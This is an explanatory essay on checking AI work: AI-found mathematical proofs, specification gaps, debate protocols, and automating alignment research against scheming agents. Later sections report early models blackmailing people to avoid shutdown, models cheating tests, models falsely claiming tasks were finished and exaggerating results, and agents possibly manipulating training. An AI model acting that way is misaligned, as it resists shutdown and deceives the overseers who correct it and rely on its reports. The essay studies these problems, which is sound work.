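Mathematicians understand some AI results much better than others. The easiest to check was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable by July 2026. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) states the conjecture for maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. A quantity called the Jacobian determines whether such a map can be undone near a given point. The conjecture is that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

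To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the Jacobian, confirms that it is a non-zero constant, and then confirms by substitution that two different inputs give the same output. The map therefore has no inverse, because that output could have come from either input.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture took more work to understand. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. An AI system built by the company Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have gone through and understood it.

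The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis had a certificate before anyone understood it. On the day it was released, Tao (2026) ranked three results by how well people understood them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and put this proof last. A proof about the equations for an ideal fluid came first because people could read it. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, came second, with a clear strategy but still in need of a proper write-up.

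*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) defines proof digestion as everything between the formal check of a proof and deep understanding by the mathematical community, including talks, surveys and textbooks. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides digestion into explaining the proof, getting other mathematicians to accept it, and working it into the standard theory. Legibility training might help with explanation, but Tao warns that very polished writing can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so readers don't know where to slow down.

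In that August 2026 essay, Tao also warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

People quickly began working to understand the Riemann proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to it, written with three AI models. The guide reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright, so parts of the argument still rest on the Lean code.

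On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a much shorter formal proof of the same theorems, in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the readable edition in about five working months, though they might still not understand it. The first argument an AI finds may therefore be far longer than necessary, which matters for the length condition. But showing this took a second round of AI work, and nobody could have known in advance how much shorter the proof would become.

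### Whether a proof has to be readable

Philosophers argued about unreadable proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check more than a thousand cases, too many for a person to check by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read through it and check it themselves. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color theorem's proof, so people who believed the result were trusting the machine and its program, much as a scientist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of proof to include a kind of experiment.

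Paul Teller, in *Computer Proof* (1980), replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't what makes it a proof, so a new way of checking doesn't change the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), pointed out that older proofs with long calculations already depended on beliefs about the world, such as the belief that whoever did the arithmetic was competent.

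Buzzard recalls in *The rise of formalism in mathematics* that Georges Gonthier checked the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2004. People could then rely on a general-purpose kernel instead of programs written for this one problem, which made the result more trustworthy but didn't make the cases readable. Still, mathematicians understood the strategy of that proof and knew why checking those cases would be enough, whereas they had to extract the strategy of the Riemann proof from the code.

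In December 2026, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. In their view, a proof is special because it gives people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, anyone can check it alone. A formal proof that nobody can grasp may be correct, but it doesn't give mathematicians ideas to discuss and build on.

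Anyone with a computer that has roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can follow Sutherland's instructions to check the Riemann proof instead of taking someone's word for it. They don't need to trust Alpöge or any other mathematician, but they do have to trust the hardware and the checkers. Detlefsen and Luker would probably say that this is like trusting a person who does a long sum.

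De Toffoli and Duede's point about ideas is stronger, since the person running the checker learns only that the theorem is true. That may be enough for oversight. For developers deciding whether to accept an AI's answer, an unreadable proof that a reliable checker has verified is better evidence than a readable argument that merely looks right.

By contrast, a second claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on the same day, was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models identified problems within about eight hours. According to McBurnett, around ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 false statements and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent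 to the hypothesis itself.

### Checking the specification instead of the steps

Proof assistants largely remove the need for people to find flaws or judge individual steps. Instead, people must check the specification, which states exactly what the proof must establish, and need good reasons to trust the checker. If the specification is mistaken, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

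Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A person might write this in Lean as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean would still accept it as well-formed. The mistake would show in this case, because a false statement has no valid proof.

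A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because a faulty program can meet it and the proof check will not reveal the fault. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that it does.

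A statement's correctness can also depend on a small detail. Alpöge's release includes theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of zeta, and their formal statements came with the release rather than from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that two of these statements use a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros whose real part is exactly 0. The statements would have been false if the inequality had allowed 0, so a person had to read them closely to see that they were right.

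Reading the specification can be a large job. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list.

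He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that this statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition left a group off the list, the statement would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But if a definition were too broad, the statement would be easier to prove.

Readers may also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard says that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more.

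Even when Lean has checked a proof of a theorem, the written proof that people read may contain mistakes, because it may be a different proof. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it.

Other fields could rely on this kind of checking only if people could state exactly what they want, in terms they can check themselves. They would also need rules that a program can apply to every step, and an AI that can write out the whole argument under those rules. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) notes that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and that checking one requires no experiments or data from the outside world. Many other tasks have neither advantage, and some have no formal specification at all.

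People also need to understand a subject to know what to ask for. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. An engineer who wants a formal proof that a pull request is safe has to decide which properties "safe" includes. If the specification assumes a newer version of a library than the production system runs, the proof may still be valid, and no kernel can detect the mismatch.

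## Judgements with no agreed standard of correctness

Most work has no formal specification, so people have to judge for themselves whether an answer is right. How far developers can rely on those judgements depends on the kind of question:

- **Taste.** The judgement makes the answer right. If a person prefers a blue button to a green one, blue is the right colour for that person. Some philosophers think questions of value work in a similar way, with people's considered judgements settling the answer.
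- **Recognition.** There is a fact, and people reliably get it right without being able to say how. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, but few could write down rules for doing so.
- **Systematic error.** There is a fact, and most people get it wrong in the same way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, which doesn't exist.

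One way to identify a question of taste is to ask whether the right answer would change if everyone changed their minds. If everyone came to prefer green, green would become the right colour, but a change of opinion wouldn't affect whether a photograph contains a bus. Distinguishing recognition from systematic error is harder, because judges can feel just as certain when they are wrong.

Many questions mix taste with fact. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where the human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge is the authority on whether they like warm weather, but they can be wrong about how long a passport takes.

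### When people's answers define the right answer

The theory of debate mostly treats all these questions alike. Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a function that takes a statement and returns "true" or "false", and their theorem has no separate standard for checking the function's answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did much the same in doubly-efficient debate. They define the right answer to a question x as M(x, H), where M is the instructions for answering x and H is the answers people would give whenever the instructions call for human judgement. Holland and colleagues keep this convention in recent work. When a debater disputes a step in the protocol they study, the verifier consults the oracle and awards the debate to whichever side the oracle supports.

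Developers usually want M(x, T), where T stands for the true answers to the same questions, but the theorems are about M(x, H). The two can differ wherever people are wrong. Suppose two perfect debaters had argued in 1880 about whether light needs a medium, and the debate ended on the question "Can a wave travel through nothing at all?" A physicist of the time would probably have said no. The debater defending the aether would then have won, and the protocol would have met its formal standards of completeness and soundness while returning a false answer.

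For questions of taste, it is fair to let people's answers define what is correct, but developers still have to decide whose answers count and how to ask for them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that asking people whether they prefer A or B may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. It also predicts that people will still disagree even when they all answer well.

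Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts contracts, where they say "correctness is defined by human judgement". This is reasonable if the judgement is a court's, since courts have the final say on what a contract means. But the people who label training data are only predicting what a court would decide, and they can easily miss a detail as small as the misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million.

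For recognition, the definition does little harm as long as H and T agree. Developers can test whether they agree by comparing people's verdicts with known answers, provided the test questions resemble the ones an AI will ask. Recognition still limits what a debate can do, because if two experts disagree about what they see and neither can explain why, the debaters have no smaller step to argue about.

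The definition is unfair when people are systematically wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the real oracle is probably flawed and ask whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong on some questions. Irving's proposal to let the challenger overwrite a limited share of the judge's answers is one attempt to make debate work despite such errors.

Replacing yes-or-no answers with percentages doesn't solve the problem, because a protocol that uses only the percentages treats matters of taste and matters of fact the same way. If 70 per cent of people say they like a wine, that figure correctly describes their tastes. But if 70 per cent say a bridge will hold, either they or the other 30 per cent are wrong.

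### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues examine what these problems mean for a plan to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They adopt a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria for success.

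Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Spotting a bus, for example, is a fuzzy task that people do well. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed.

In this plan, each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to make the next generation safe. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. The plan only works if the first agent isn't scheming.

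Bowkis and colleagues assume that it is, and also that no agent deliberately sabotages the research. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong, because it depends on at least two hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks:

- **Judging what the tests mean.** Developers can't safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much the results reveal about the real system.
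- **Combining the evidence.** Researchers have to turn many uncertain findings into one probability, although the findings may share the same flaws.

Even tasks with clear success criteria can involve decisions that have no agreed right answer. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the situation, and how to interpret an ambiguous response. A reviewer could confirm that the code runs correctly without noticing that the agent looked for the wrong behaviours.

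### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training for approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers tend to miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, models can identify who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model taking a test might detect the test's origin from details that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

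Agents can also produce research much faster than people can read it, and hurried reviewers miss more. Later, agents may also invent the measures that other agents try to score well on. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

The hardest errors to find would be in arguments that people can't evaluate at all. An AI might justify a safety method with concepts that have no human equivalent, or with patterns it learned from more data than anyone could read. The existence condition then fails, and a mistake could go unnoticed if developers accepted the argument because the AI had usually been right before.

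Most of these are reasons to expect a problem, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human errors. They acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

### Five studies with the same flaw

Sound studies can still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion if they treat the studies as more independent than they are. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new agent is scheming. Researchers run five studies, each of which gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time whether or not the agent is scheming, and all five indicate that it is safe.

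If the errors are independent, each result multiplies the odds of safety over scheming by nine, and the five together multiply them by 9⁵, or 59,049. If all the errors come from one shared assumption, the studies are either all right or all wrong, and the five results together multiply the odds only by nine.

In an intermediate case, there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared assumption fails and makes every study wrong. Otherwise, each study has an independent chance of about 5.3 per cent of being wrong, which keeps its overall error rate at 10 per cent.

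| Source of the errors | Chance that the agent is scheming after five reassuring results |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.002% |
| About half from a shared assumption | 6.5% |
| Entirely from a shared assumption | 10% |

Someone who wrongly assumed independence in the intermediate case would underestimate the danger by a factor of almost 4,000, even with the right error rate for every study.

More studies of the same kind wouldn't help. If 50 studies all indicated safety, the chance of scheming in the intermediate case would rise to 44 per cent. If the shared assumption were sound and the agent were safe, a few of the 50 would probably have given the wrong result by chance, so perfect agreement suggests that the assumption has failed.

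Researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Checking the papers in pairs can miss some connections. Suppose studies A and B each fail or succeed like independent coin tosses, and study C fails when exactly one of them fails. Any two of the studies look unrelated, but their results together determine the third.

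The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed agents couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods handle this badly, because most assume the parts are easy to combine. Prover-estimator debate does require the estimator to say how likely subclaims are to be true together, but a human verdict on one subclaim is little evidence of whether two would be false together.

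Developers could rely on a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them, which might be an agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a body of research into a few new papers. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new papers. People would have less to read and fewer connections to model, although an error shared by all the original papers could remain in the condensed ones.

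### Learning from outcomes

Science has often reached truths that nobody could have confirmed in advance by judging an argument. In 1880 physicists wrongly believed in the aether, and better debates might not have changed their minds. They abandoned the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. If experiments eventually expose mistakes, people don't need to judge every step correctly the first time.

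Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated correction explains much of science's success, but they note that it works better in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, than in psychology. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that resembles ordinary experimental science, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. But for some alignment research they have to rely on thinking alone, as they do in philosophy, in predicting the distant future and in some political debates, where their record is much weaker.

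In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Otherwise, he said, researchers with good ideas couldn't convince anyone else, and everyone would have to come up with the same ideas independently. This is a reasonable argument that experts can recognise good research, but a less convincing one that they can reject bad research. Leike acknowledged that an AI might produce proposals that only look good.

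People also need to survive their mistakes to learn from them. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a patient an untested drug shows whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it in a dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on people.

Griffin thinks developers can increase the risk gradually when they train AI to make money. They could start with a simulated trading account, then use a real one, and eventually reward the AI for raising a company's value. A company might lose a lot of money and still try again. The most direct test of whether a superintelligent AI is safe would be to release it, but developers might not get a second attempt.

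This reply doesn't apply to failures that developers can recover from, and AI companies have already corrected many of those. The disagreement is about whether failures in weaker systems resemble the ones that would matter later. If AI improves gradually and each generation fails in much the same ways as the last, developers can learn from small failures. They would get no warning from a model that misbehaved only after people could no longer stop it.

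A comment on Leike's 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* adds that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same ones. People can provide some independent review while they still read the important results, but the comment argues that small fuzzy decisions occur throughout the research process and that checking them all would be impractical.

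### Training on what people can check

If people can't judge a task and can't safely wait for the outcome, developers can train a model on related tasks that people can judge and hope that its skill and honesty carry over. This approach relies on the transfer rule in Christiano's definition of accessible information.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest. Because developers can't judge such designs, they could instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can look up. To predict well, the agent might have to learn what makes models behave honestly. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent could become very good at predicting misleading results. Developers also couldn't directly measure whether the skill had carried over to designing experiments, because that would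 require judging the designs.

Bowkis and colleagues think models' success at writing is weak evidence that training on crisp tasks improves performance on fuzzy ones, because people judge writing fairly well and developers have trained models on those judgements directly.

Leike is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that developers can leave aligning a superintelligence to an AI if they first build one that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves. In his view, experts would still be able to follow this AI's work. He also thinks researchers can measure progress in much of the field.

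One such measure is performance gap recovered. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's flawed labels, as a stand-in for training a superhuman AI on flawed human judgements. Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model is right 75 per cent of the time after learning from it but would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. The strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Calculating the measure requires correct labels, so researchers can't use it directly on questions that nobody can answer reliably.

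Leike reports that simple training methods worked well against some bad behaviour in 2025. Most of the early models he discusses were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training examples, prompts and artificial data for its reward model, and the problem almost disappeared from its tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This result is encouraging, but people can recognise blackmail when they read it. Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models write.

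Anthropic had less success with hard fuzzy tasks, which its scalable oversight researchers focused on for much of 2025 without much progress. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the methods had little to improve. If he is right, the result is better evidence about those test tasks than about whether skills can carry over to other fuzzy work.

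Honest behaviour may not carry over reliably either. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of two models from April 2026. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of attempts. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from personal experience that models exaggerate what they have done and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Such behaviour would be expected if training rewards work for looking good where checking is weak, but this doesn't establish that training is the cause.

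Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether skills carry over by using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or by recreating research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Completed projects are probably the better test of systematic error, since even the experts may have expected the wrong result when the work began. But researchers can use only projects whose outcomes someone could safely observe.
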